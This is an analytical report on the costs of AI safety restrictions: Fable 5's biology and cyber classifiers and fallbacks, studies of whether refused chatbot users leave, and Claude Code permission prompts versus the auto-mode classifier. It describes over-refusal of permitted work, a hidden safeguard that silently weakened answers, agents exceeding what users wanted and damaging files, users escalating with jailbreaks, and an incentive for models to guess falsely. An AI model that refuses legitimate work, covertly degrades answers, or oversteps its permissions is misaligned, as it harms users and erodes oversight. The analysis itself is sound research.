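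In a statement that Willison reproduced, Anthropic said it had kept the safeguard hidden for a technical reason. People can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be more robust, while an invisible one can be narrower, with "very few false positives". A spokesperson warned Goldman that users might see more mistaken blocks after the change. The visible safeguard may therefore have a worse trigger rate, but it is probably still better for the people it affects, because a notice lets them reword the request or use another model, when they might otherwise spend a week looking for the fault in secretly weakened code.

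### Benchmarks run with the filters on

Outside testers couldn't turn the filters off, so their scores for Fable 5 include the filters' effects. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* collects several of these scores. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, saw Fable 5 fall back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly on science questions. Artificial Analysis chose the index's ten tests for their content, and science questions are probably more common in them than in ordinary conversations, which would explain why the rate is higher than Anthropic's 5%.

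Vals AI, which produced the two GPQA Diamond scores mentioned earlier, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Counting refusals as failures, instead of letting Opus 4.8 answer, cut the GPQA score from 93.18% to 55.56% and moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. The same change lowered its score on Vals AI's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so a reader who saw only that index would miss how much the filters affected GPQA.

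The higher GPQA score includes answers from the weaker model, so the gap between the two scores mainly measures the value of having a fallback. The scores can also be used to estimate how much the filter itself lowered performance. Out of every 100 questions, Fable 5 answered about 56 correctly, and Opus 4.8 correctly answered another 38 that the filter had blocked. An unfiltered Fable 5 could have gained at most the remaining 7 or so, so the filter lowered the score by no more than about 7 points with the fallback on. With the fallback off, the loss is between 38 and 44 points, assuming that Fable 5 would have done at least as well as Opus on the blocked questions.

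A setting determines which of these losses a user suffers. In Claude's own apps, the fallback is on unless the user turns it off. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that developers who use the API, which lets other companies build Claude into their products, have to turn it on themselves. Until they do, a blocked request returns a reason for the refusal but no answer. According to the help page, it also returns the standard web code for a successful request, so a program that checks only for error codes may not detect the refusal. A student using a chemistry tutor built this way might see only an empty reply.

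Benchmarks don't measure some costs. Anthropic requires all users of Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts and answers for 30 days, partly to detect attacks. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of abstract reasoning tests, declined to run its verified tests on the model because it didn't want to expose its private questions. A hospital or law firm might have stayed away for a similar reason, losing the whole product without triggering a filter.

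### Two comparisons that don't isolate the filter

Agents' Last Exam tests AI agents on long tasks that they carry out on their own. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone and 17.6% of those on which the filter brought in Opus 4.8. The filter may not account for the whole 5.2-point gap, because it diverted tasks by subject, and many of those were scientific. If the diverted tasks were harder, Fable 5 would have scored lower on them even without the filter.

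We can check this against results from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which wasn't subject to Anthropic's filter. It apparently scored 23.8% on the tasks that Fable 5 handled alone and 24.0% on the full set, so the diverted tasks were not noticeably harder for it. This makes a real loss more likely, but the size of the loss is still uncertain. Fable 5 beat Opus 4.8 by 7 points on the tasks it handled alone, so a loss of 7 points on the diverted tasks would be about as plausible as 5. Fable 5 had also done part of the work on some of the diverted tasks before the switch. Anthropic could measure the loss by running Fable 5 on the diverted tasks with the filter off.

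Even the share of tasks diverted is unclear. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, but its combined score of 22.0% implies that the filter diverted only about 15%. The two figures may measure different things.

The other comparison comes from Mercor, a company that tests AI models on professional work. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that Fable 5 scored 54.8% on APEX-SWE, Mercor's software engineering benchmark, after the July relaunch, roughly 10 points lower than in June. Mercor blames the new cyber classifier, but the model's settings, its servers or Mercor's testing software could also have changed between the two tests.

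The pattern of the losses suggests that the classifier caused them. Nearly all of the fall was in Observability, the half of the benchmark that involves debugging from the records of running software, where the score dropped from 69.67% to 50.33%. The score on the other half, Integration, fell by only 2 points, and the score on APEX-Agents, a separate test of office work, barely changed. A general decline in the model would probably have lowered all three scores. Anthropic had also warned that debugging would suffer. Chance is unlikely to explain the 19-point fall in Observability, because even if that half had only 100 tasks, with one attempt at each, the margin of error on the difference would be about 13 points.

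The size of the fall is harder to explain. Averaging the two halves gives Fable 5 about 65.5% in June, roughly 20 points above Opus 4.8's 45.3%. If its lead was also 20 points in Observability, sending every Observability task to Opus would have lowered the score there by about 20 points, so the filter would have had to divert nearly all of them to produce the observed fall. A very broad filter could have done that, but Fable 5's lead may also have been larger in Observability, or tasks may have gone worse when one model took over from another halfway through. Mercor's post doesn't give the number of fallbacks, which would help to decide between these explanations. If Fable 5 also did worse on tasks where no fallback occurred, something other than the filter must have changed.

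### What the later updates changed

Anthropic cut biology fallbacks by 85% in August by retraining the classifier with more detailed rules about harmless uses. Not every biologist will have benefited. Suppose there were 100 fallbacks before the update, 90 on everyday health and school questions and 10 on professional research in virology or drug design. After the update there are 15. Anthropic still blocks much of the professional work, so those 15 could include all 10 of the original research requests. In that case, fallbacks on everyday questions would have fallen by 94%, while fallbacks on research would not have fallen at all.

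The amount users lose from each remaining fallback may also have changed. By August, blocked biology questions went to Claude Opus 5, which *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes as cheaper than Fable 5 and better at many tasks. For a simple question about symptoms, the switch might have caused only brief irritation. It would still have mattered for advanced biology, because Anthropic chose Opus 5 as the fallback for its weaker abilities there. The loss per fallback can therefore fall while the trigger rate stays constant, or rise if the main model improves and the fallback doesn't.

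In cybersecurity, by contrast, Anthropic widened the safety margin again with Fable 5.1, released in September, because the model was better at hacking. It reported fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch, but acknowledged that the safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. False positives could fall despite the wider margin if the classifier became better at recognising harmless work, but the reported fall depends on the narrower definition of a false positive that Anthropic had adopted by then.

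Kelly, writing on the blog of the software vendor Waxell, quotes another figure from Anthropic, that users of its coding tool Claude Code could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards. Kelly then describes this as 60% fewer false positives, although some interventions are correct blocks. The figure is also relative to the previous safeguards on Fable 5. If those were the stricter ones from July, part of the reduction only reversed an earlier increase in interventions.

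Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) confirms that the newest public version keeps strong safeguards in both biology and security. On its current help page, Anthropic advises against using the Fable models for professional biology research and warns people doing routine security work to expect high fallback rates. Blocked security requests still go to Opus 4.8, although Anthropic has since released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. The page also lists biology among the categories with the lowest false positive rates as of September. Mistaken blocks now seem to be less of a problem for people with health questions than for programmers and security staff.

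### Whether the people affected would have been better off waiting

The narrower classifier arrived 58 days after launch, which supports Anthropic's claim that waiting for a better biology filter would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Fable 5 was offline for 19 of those days, so the early release gave people in other fields about 39 days of use. Waiting would not obviously have helped biologists, who would have had no access to Fable 5 in June or July either way. A later release might have made them wait longer, because Anthropic uses the traffic it retains to find and reduce false positives.

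Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, told followers that concentrating these capabilities slows scientific progress and is "net negative for humanity". Neyshabur was mainly criticizing the limits on AI development, but the complaint also applies to biology. If a filter delays research into a disease, much of the loss falls on patients, and comparisons of Claude users don't measure that loss. If biologists are a small share of users, their own losses would also barely change an average over all users.

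The argument about delay is weaker for the cyber classifier added in July. By Anthropic's account, the bypass it blocks exposed only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. The classifier therefore added little safety, and it mistakenly blocked programmers more often. Fable 5's 9.5-point lead over Opus 4.8 in Mercor's July test suggests that programmers were still better off than without Fable 5. But the realistic alternative to adding the classifier may have been a longer suspension, in which case some of the burden on programmers came from the government's intervention rather than Anthropic's judgement about what to block.

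Security researchers have a more lasting problem than biologists with everyday questions. Penetration testers break into systems with the owner's permission, and Anthropic accepts that what separates their work from a crime is who is doing it and under what authority. A classifier can't reliably determine either from the conversation alone. Better training can get it to classify "What is protein?" as harmless, but a tester hired by a bank and a criminal trying to rob it can send the same request for an exploit. To help only the tester, Anthropic has to check who is asking, which it has begun to do through verification programmes.

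## Chat refusals and whether refused users leave

Someone who gets a refusal from a chatbot may reword the question, ask about something else or leave. Chat logs record much of this. But as in other log studies, a company can't measure the effect of refusals just by comparing users who got a refusal with users who got an answer, because the two groups differ from the start.

### Why refused and answered users are hard to compare

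Users who are refused have usually asked for different things from users who are helped. Someone who wants an insult to shout at a neighbour will probably leave after one reply, whether or not it contains the insult. Someone debugging a program will probably send another message whatever the first reply says. If the chatbot refuses the first person and helps the second, the log will record refused users leaving more often, even though the refusal changed nobody's behaviour.

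Users of Koala-13b, an early open chatbot, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue a conversation after a refusal than after an answer. When Kireyev adjusted for what people had asked, the gap shrank to 3 points. Most of the original gap arose because people who send risky prompts are less likely to continue anyway. In one sample of GPT-4o-mini conversations, refused users continued 2 points more often before adjustment. After adjustment, they continued about 5 points less often, although that estimate was too imprecise to rule out no difference.

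Users also have different reasons to stay, such as an employer that pays for only one assistant. Adjusting for prompt wording would not remove those differences.

### How RAW compares similar prompts

Kireyev's method, RAW ("Refusal Aversion in the Wild"), relies on the fact that chatbots generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal in one conversation and an answer in another. In one log of GPT-4 Turbo, ten conversations began with an identical request for a cartoon episode in which a character hypnotises her cousin into acting like a dog. The model refused nine times and wrote the episode once. Nothing in the prompt explains why that one user got an answer, so the ten conversations resemble a small experiment.

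Kireyev analysed 354,127 English conversations with 15 models, drawn from two public collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains conversations from a 2023 research demo that let people choose among many models. WildChat comes from free chatbots that ran OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. Four of the models appear in two samples each, so there are 19 combinations of model and sample, 13 of which had enough data for a reasonably precise estimate.

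An AI judge labelled the first reply in each conversation as a refusal or not. The outcome is whether the user then sent another message. Kireyev kept only prompts that scored above a threshold on OpenAI's moderation tool, which estimates how risky a text is, because refusals are concentrated among those prompts. The threshold is so low that an exam question about facial nerves scored above it.

Exact duplicates are too rare to support the whole study, so the method also has to compare prompts that are merely similar. Software turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers designed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. From the embedding and the moderation score, one statistical model estimates *e*, the chance that the chatbot refuses the prompt. Another estimates *m*, the chance that the user continues if the chatbot answers. If *Y* is 1 for a user who continued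 and 0 for one who didn't, the estimated effect is

[ sum over refused conversations of (*Y* − *m*) − sum over answered conversations of (*Y* − *m*) × *e* / (1 − *e*) ] / number of refused conversations.

The first sum compares what refused users did with what the model predicted they would have done if answered. The second corrects that prediction using its errors for users who were answered, giving the most weight to those whose prompts looked likely to be refused.

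For one of the nine refused cartoon requests, *m* was 0.29 and the user didn't continue, which contributes −0.29. For the one answered request, *m* was 0.37 and *e* was about 0.5. That user didn't continue either, which contributes about +0.37 because the prediction was too high for users who get an answer. Over all 36,410 GPT-4 Turbo conversations in that sample, the formula gives a fall of 13.4 points. This average effect applies only to users whose prompts GPT-4 Turbo refused.

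### What Kireyev found

The table shows the 13 more precise estimates. Kireyev drew two samples from WildChat, one from general traffic and one that oversampled risky prompts, and analysed only the risky prompts in both. The continuation rates are approximate, calculated from the estimated effects and error thresholds that Kireyev published.

| Model and sample | Continue after an answer | Continue after a refusal | Effect in percentage points (95% interval) |
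|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 (WildChat, risky) | 34% | 17% | −17.4 (−28.3 to −6.5) |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 (WildChat, risky) | 27% | 14% | −13.4 (−19.7 to −7.1) |
| Vicuna-33b (LMSYS) | 30% | 18% | −11.9 (−16.0 to −7.7) |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 (WildChat, risky) | 31% | 21% | −9.8 (−14.8 to −4.9) |
| GPT-4o (WildChat, general) | 18% | 11% | −7.6 (−12.6 to −2.7) |
| Vicuna-13b (LMSYS) | 30% | 23% | −7.1 (−12.7 to −1.4) |
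| GPT-4o-mini (WildChat, risky) | 15% | 10% | −4.9 (−11.5 to +1.8) |
| Koala-13b (LMSYS) | 11% | 8% | −3.1 (−6.4 to +0.2) |
| GPT-4o (WildChat, risky) | 10% | 7% | −2.9 (−4.4 to −1.5) |
| GPT-4o-mini (WildChat, general) | 3% | 2% | −1.0 (−2.4 to +0.4) |
| GPT-4.1-mini (WildChat, risky) | under 2% | under 2% | −0.2 (−0.7 to +0.3) |
| Llama-13b, without chat training (LMSYS) | 8% | 8% | +0.3 (−1.2 to +1.8) |
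| GPT-3.5 Turbo (WildChat, risky) | 24% | 32% | +8.2 (−5.9 to +22.2) |

In seven of the 13 rows, the whole interval is below zero. In those rows, a refusal cut the chance that the user continued by about 3 to 17 percentage points. The relative reductions were more similar, all between a quarter and a half.

In Kireyev's two GPT-4o samples, the effect of a refusal was 2.6 times as large in general traffic as in the riskier sample. Kireyev concludes that the effect depends partly on who is using the model. That is probably true, but the proportional falls in the continuation rate were much closer, at 42% and 29%. People in the riskier sample rarely continued even after an answer, so a refusal could not lower their rate by as much.

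The same problem makes the GPT-4.1-mini result hard to interpret. Fewer than 2% of users continued after an answer, so refusals could hardly lower that rate, and the very narrow interval close to zero doesn't show that users didn't mind them. Some of these users may also have been computer programs. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) found that much of WildChat's later traffic consists of near-identical templated prompts for jobs such as translation, and they left conversations from September 2024 onwards out of their main analysis. The GPT-4.1-mini sample dates from April to July 2025, and its 20,690 conversations came from only about 1,000 internet addresses.

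Kireyev also notes that the effect shrank across three successive GPT-4 versions, from 17.4 to 13.4 to 9.8 points. The total drop of 7.6 points has a margin of error of about 12 points, so it could easily be chance, though it could also mean that refusals became less off-putting.

### How well the estimates hold up

Many people in the logs had several conversations, so treating each conversation as independent makes the results look more certain than they are. The interval for GPT-3.5 Turbo would then run from +6.0 to +10.3, which would look like strong evidence that refusals make people continue. Grouping the conversations by IP address made the interval more than six times as wide, and it included zero.

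Kireyev also repeated the analysis with other ways of comparing prompts. The crudest matched prompts only on their moderation scores, and in one case it paired a request for code to "destroy world" with the exam question about facial nerves. Matching on the embedding as well typically gave results within about a point of the main estimate. But for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 it gave a fall of 30.6 points, compared with 17.4 in the main estimate, so the size of that effect is quite uncertain even though every method found a fall.

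The AI judge might also mistake a cautious answer for a refusal. When a different judge relabelled the conversations, all seven of the clear effects remained negative. Six were still statistically significant, though the confidence intervals didn't account for repeat users. Changes over time seem to matter less. GPT-4 Turbo's refusal rate tripled between November 2023 and March 2024, but adding the date to the analysis moved the estimate by only about a tenth of a point.

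None of these checks can detect a cause that the data don't record. For example, experienced users may know how to phrase a request so that the model accepts it, and may also tend to have longer conversations. If the embedding misses the differences in phrasing, RAW would wrongly attribute the resulting gap to refusals. Kireyev calculated how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to overturn each result. For six of the 13 rows, it would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal between otherwise similar prompts. A weaker factor could overturn the other rows, in some cases simply because they contain few usable pairs.

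There is fairly strong evidence that refusals by several of these models ended some conversations early, but it is much less certain how many they ended.

### Requests that a model always refuses

RAW needs prompts that have a real chance of being refused and a real chance of being answered. If a model refuses a kind of request 95 times out of 100, the five answered conversations must represent all 95 refused ones, so the formula gives each a weight of 19. One unusual user among the five could change the result considerably. If the model refuses every time, there are no users with answered requests to compare against, and the estimate depends entirely on guesses from other kinds of prompts.

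This happened with Llama-2-13b-chat, which refused 68% of the risky prompts in its sample. The estimated chance of a refusal was above 90% for nearly half of those prompts. The resulting interval was 23 points wide, so Kireyev left the model out of the main results. The method works worst on the strictest models, which are often the ones a company would most like to check.

The results mainly describe borderline requests, and users may react differently to consistent refusals. A novelist who is refused a violent scene might try again and succeed, but a toxicologist who is refused an answer to every question about lethal doses soon learns that the product is useless for work and has a much better reason to leave.

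RAW would also work poorly on some filters. A classifier whose only input is the prompt will normally make the same decision whenever the text is the same, which leaves none of the random variation RAW relies on. A filter as broad as the one on Claude Fable 5 at launch would probably be very hard to study with RAW.

### What another message means

Kireyev used an AI judge to sort the messages that users sent after a refusal. Of the non-empty messages, 58% repeated or reworded the request, and another 20% escalated with tactics such as jailbreaks. About 8% were complaints, compared with 1% of messages sent after the model answered.

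This explains the odd result for GPT-3.5 Turbo. In that sample, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty. An empty message made the model try again, and it often then produced the content it had refused. Counting these messages as engagement would make refusals look good for business.

Kireyev argues that the measured falls are conservative because some of the users who continued were unhappy. This is reasonable if the aim is to count satisfied users who continue, but users who stop may also be satisfied. About two thirds of the March 2023 GPT-4 users sent nothing more after getting an answer, and many of them presumably had what they came for. If a student asks for a limerick, gets it and closes the window, RAW records the same outcome as when the student is refused and gives up. Refused users could therefore continue at the same rate as answered users even if every refused user lost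 something.

Someone who abandons a conversation may still use the product. In one pair Kireyev describes, the same internet address sent GPT-4 Turbo an almost identical prompt twice in a month. The user dropped the conversation in which the model refused and continued the one in which it answered. If the refusal came first, the user had come back and tried again. This may be common, because in the three largest risky samples, both prompts came from the same address in about 80% of the closely matched pairs. RAW would count many of these people as lost when they had only opened a new chat.

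RAW also doesn't separate legitimate users from those who wanted something harmful, so its estimates aren't a pure measure of user cost.

Kireyev says the method measures whether people drop out of a conversation, not whether they close an account. The data could hardly show account closures, since WildChat's chatbots were free and needed no login. Such open access may also have attracted unusual users. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that some came to test the model's limits with explicit or prohibited requests. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat's users resembled the most active of about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Kireyev warns against applying the numbers to ordinary consumer products and recommends that companies run the method on their own logs.

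The wording of refusals has also changed. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models for *You Shouldn't Have Asked*. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in over 90% of their refusals, but those from early 2026 did so in at most 4%. Across all 16 models, 70% of refusals gave an ethical reason, usually that the request was harmful or wrong. Wording may well affect how users react. In Kireyev's data on GPT-4 Turbo, short refusals reduced continuation by 16.6 points and long ones by 9.6, although the intervals overlap.

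### Users who disappear from the data

A company that tracks its users for longer faces survivorship bias, because its figures for current users leave out the people who left over a restriction.

Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 users who each have one session a month. A filter blocks 40% of sessions from the 1,000 biologists among them and 1% of sessions from the other 9,000 users. That makes 400 blocked sessions for biologists and 90 for everyone else, an overall trigger rate of 4.9%. Over the next few months, 700 of the biologists give up and leave.

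| | At the start | After 700 biologists leave |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists | 1,000 | 300 |
| Other users | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Blocked sessions a month | 490 | 210 |
| Trigger rate | 4.9% | about 2.3% |
| Sessions per active user | 1 | 1 |

The trigger rate has more than halved, although the filter is the same. Complaints would probably fall too, and usage per active user hasn't changed. A manager looking at these figures might conclude that the filter had become more precise. A fall in the trigger rate on live traffic, for Fable 5 or any other product, could be partly due to refused users leaving.

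The trigger rate can also fall without anyone leaving, if people stop asking the questions that get blocked. A biologist who still uses the chatbot to write emails, but takes every biology question elsewhere, would count as a retained user with no blocks. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used votes on chatbot answers to model this behaviour, allowing refusals to affect both which model people choose and whether they send it risky prompts.

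New users can also change the averages. Between April and September 2024, the share of Copilot conversations that were simple factual lookups fell from 62% to 49%, while more complex tasks became more common. Hicke and Tomlinson followed individual users and found that most had barely changed their habits. The shift came mainly from newer users who behaved differently from the start, rather than from people learning to use the tool better. A similar change in who uses a product could make a filter seem to be getting better or worse.

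The most important remedy is to choose a group of users at the start and keep all of them in the analysis. In the example, the company would divide each month's sessions by the original 10,000 users, and average usage would fall from 1 to 0.93. It could also calculate the block rate separately for biologists and for everyone else, then weight the two rates by the original mix of users. The result would still be 4.9%, which is correct because the filter hasn't changed.

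The company should also count departures as a separate outcome. Some of the 700 biologists may have left for reasons other than the filter, so the company needs a comparison group. Suppose that 100 biologists left from a randomly chosen group of the same size with a narrower filter. The wider filter would then have caused about 600 of the 700 departures. This comparison would still miss people who heard about the blocks and never signed up.

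Usage records might show that a conversation ended, but they can't show why the user left or where they went, so the company also has to ask. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 53 people about refusals in conversations about mental health, then interviewed 16 of them (six users and ten mental health professionals). One user had switched from ChatGPT to Gemini after refusals. Another was angry and sad at first, but later decided that ChatGPT had been right to recommend getting help.

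The sample is far too small to show how common each reaction is, and only 13 of the 32 users surveyed had experienced such a refusal. A company surveying former customers would have a similar problem if only the angriest ones replied. It could partly correct for this by contacting a random sample of those who left and following up with people who don't respond.

### Experiments with paid participants

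Researchers can avoid the selection problem by randomly choosing who gets a refusal. The available experiments do this with paid volunteers, and they are more useful for comparing kinds of refusal than for measuring how many people leave.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, recruited 480 people through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants. Each person read eight requests, each with an innocent or malicious reason behind it. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be compiling a light-hearted book or looking for material to offend people. Participants then rated a response the researchers had prepared in advance, which could be a full answer, a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, an offer of related information, or a partial answer that gave only general information.

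People liked full answers best and partial answers second best. A partial answer lowered ratings of helpfulness, satisfaction, willingness to use the chatbot again and similar measures by less than half as much as a flat refusal. The assigned reason for asking had very little effect on the ratings.

This is useful evidence about first impressions, but it doesn't show that partial answers harm users less than refusals do. The researchers made the partial answers deliberately vague and included no notice that anything was withheld. Participants rated them immediately and never had to use the information. A pharmacist who gets a vague reply about a drug interaction may be pleased at first, then find that it doesn't settle the case. A clear refusal and a quick search elsewhere might have been better. The same objection applied to Fable 5's hidden safeguard, which weakened some answers without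 notifying the user.

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how often a system can refuse and whether explanations help. They assigned 599 Prolific participants to five groups balanced by characteristics such as age and education. Everyone saw 18 questions with prepared responses, some correct and some false. One group saw no refusals, two groups saw two refusals each, and the other two saw four. For each number of refusals, one group was told only that the AI was unable to answer, and the other was also given a short reason.

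| Refusals among the 18 responses | Satisfaction without a reason (1 to 5) | Satisfaction with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

The explanation clearly increased satisfaction when refusals were rare, but when they were more frequent, the increase was small enough to be due to chance. Even with an explanation, people were much less satisfied with a refusal than with an answer. They preferred false answers to refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than correct ones. A developer that judged its refusals by satisfaction alone would therefore have a reason to let the model guess instead of refusing.

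The refusals didn't seem to lower participants' ratings of the other responses. Participants who saw no refusals gave an average rating of 3.38. If those who saw two explained refusals had also rated their other 16 responses at 3.38, their overall average would have been (16 × 3.38 + 2 × 1.91) / 18, or about 3.22. It was 3.21. Ratings of the system as a whole also didn't differ significantly between the five groups. This supports the assumption that a restriction doesn't make users worse off on requests it doesn't apply to, at least during a study that took most participants about 17 minutes.

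These refusals were about missing or conflicting information, not safety, and people seem to take safety refusals worse. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed nearly 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same prompt. Normal answers won 36% of their comparisons, refusals for technical reasons 16%, and refusals on ethical grounds 8%. The short explanations that Nahar and colleagues tested might therefore be less effective when a model refuses because the request looks dangerous. Chatbot Arena votes show which response people preferred, but a refusal there may do users no harm, because they can usually read the other model's answer beside it.

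Paid participants' behavior is also weak evidence of whether real users would leave. They didn't choose the questions and usually don't need the answers. Nahar and colleagues paid $2.94 for completing the study, so even someone who hated the refusals had a reason to finish. Zheng and colleagues asked people how willing they would be to use the chatbot again, but saying no had no consequences for them. A real customer who leaves might lose saved conversations and have to learn another product, which could make leaving rarer than the ratings suggest. But a customer who gets refusals at work every week for months may eventually leave, even if two refusals in 17 minutes would hardly have bothered them.

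## Permission prompts in Claude Code

A permission prompt can burden users even when they get everything they asked for. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. In manual mode, it waits for approval before most of these actions. A developer who asks it to fix a failing test may have to approve one command to run the test, another to install a missing library, and a third to run the test again.

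### What an interruption costs

Permission prompts burden users partly by taking their attention. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. One randomly chosen group had to approve every action. For another, a model let eight actions through and participants decided on the other ten. The first group spent an average of 142 seconds deciding, and the second spent 120. The eight extra prompts therefore added less than three seconds each, compared with an average of about eight seconds per prompt across all 18. Automating the easy decisions may save less time than the number of prompts suggests.

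Permission prompts also cause delays, because the agent does nothing until someone answers. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about three customers, describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. It worked until 5 a.m. and produced three finished code changes. If it had asked for permission at 10:05, it might have sat idle all night. The same prompt would have delayed a developer watching the screen by a few seconds.

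Some people want permission prompts. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. One interviewee complained of having to click "every 10 seconds", but 22% of the survey respondents who answered questions about permissions said they refuse blanket approval and prefer to decide each time. These respondents might see the removal of prompts as a loss.

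### The alternatives to asking

Developers can run Claude Code in a sandbox, a sealed-off area where its commands can't reach the rest of the computer. This is safe but inconvenient, because the developer has to configure each new capability, and some tasks need network access. Developers can also use a mode that bypasses permissions and lets Claude Code run almost everything without asking.

Anthropic introduced a third option, auto mode, in March 2026. A classifier reviews riskier actions in place of the user, while Claude can read files and edit code inside the project without review. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and usually tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code resumes asking the user. Auto mode became the default on most individual and team plans in August. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission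 mode*, it is now the starting mode for all interactive sessions in the terminal and the code editor VS Code, unless the user or an administrator has chosen another.

Auto mode also hinders users, since the classifier sometimes blocks harmless actions. Whether it leaves developers better off depends on how much the prompts hindered them and how much protection the prompts gave.

### What a high approval rate shows

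Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March, reports that users approved 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, puts the figure at 97% and suggests that many users approve by reflex.

Developers may well approve prompts without reading them, but the approval rate is poor evidence of it. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. A developer who reads every prompt and refuses only the dangerous commands will approve 99.9% of prompts, compared with 100% for a developer who approves them all without reading. The rates are almost identical, although only the first developer stops the dangerous commands.

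The approval rate can also rise because some users have turned prompts off. Suppose half of all prompts go to developers doing unusual work, who refuse 9% of them, and half go to developers doing routine work, who refuse 3%. The overall approval rate is 94%. If the first group turns prompts off, the rate rises to 97%, even though nobody is reading less carefully. The same survivorship bias can make a chatbot's filter look more precise after refused users leave. The rate would fall instead if the users who turned prompts off had been approving everything.

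Many developers had stopped seeing prompts by June 2026, when 25% of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode. Some of them may have been working in isolated containers, where Anthropic considers the mode appropriate. Others were probably tired of being asked. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that 80 involved automatic approval, which some users had turned on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. Those 80 reports show one way that excessive prompts can reduce safety, but they don't show how risky automatic approval is, because the study didn't count sessions that ended without damage.

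When Salerno and colleagues asked practitioners, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim, and 21% said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate how careful they are, so their actual attention is probably lower.

Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, compared with 3% of permission requests. This gap doesn't show that users should refuse more commands, because rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for changes and most commands don't need any.

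### The study with planted commands

To test whether people read permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not what it was measuring. During each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command that the tester should have refused. Approving it did no damage.

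The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also published how often they disagreed, which gives the full breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If the classifier had already been running, also asking the testers about every command would have stopped only six more dangerous commands, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

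These results suggest that unread prompts take a lot of time for the protection they give. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous and each prompt takes three seconds, users spend about 8.3 hours answering prompts for each dangerous command they see. If they refuse 13.6% of dangerous commands, they spend about 61 hours for each one they stop. Careful users who take ten seconds per prompt and refuse 90% of dangerous commands would spend about 31 hours. Clicking through quickly therefore roughly doubles the time spent per dangerous command stopped. Even 61 hours could be worthwhile if the command would have erased a hospital's records.

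The study probably overstates how careless developers are on their own projects. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and they may have assumed nothing in a test environment could do real harm. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, and the classifier may do worse on subtler ones. In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. It missed 17% of them, with a margin of error from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic concluded at the time that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

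The August post doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the testers' sessions. Without that figure, the classifier's score on dangerous commands is hard to interpret, because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the drop could also occur because people who approve everything get through prompts faster and so reach 50 more often. Randomizing when the dangerous command appeared wouldn't fully solve this problem if the vendor measured timing by prompts already answered, because fast and slow testers would still reach different totals.

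People did much better in Yan's experiment. Participants who were asked to approve each action blocked 60% of the ones that went beyond their instructions, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling. But seven of the 18 actions went beyond instructions, so participants had good reason to stay alert. The prompts also described each action in plain language, and the whole session took about 11 minutes. A developer who sees one dangerous command among hundreds of technical ones has a much harder job. Fewer and clearer prompts might therefore protect users better than the current ones, while interrupting them less.

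### The claim that auto mode users ship 25% more

Anthropic reported in an August post that among customers on its Team and Enterprise plans, "auto mode users ship about 25% more PRs." A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues usually review before it becomes part of the product. If permission prompts accounted for that difference, they would be one of the most burdensome restrictions in any AI product.

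Anthropic hasn't published how it calculated this figure. The post doesn't identify the comparison group or the period, and it gives no margin of error. Anthropic may have compared users of auto mode with everyone else, or compared the same users before and after they switched to it.

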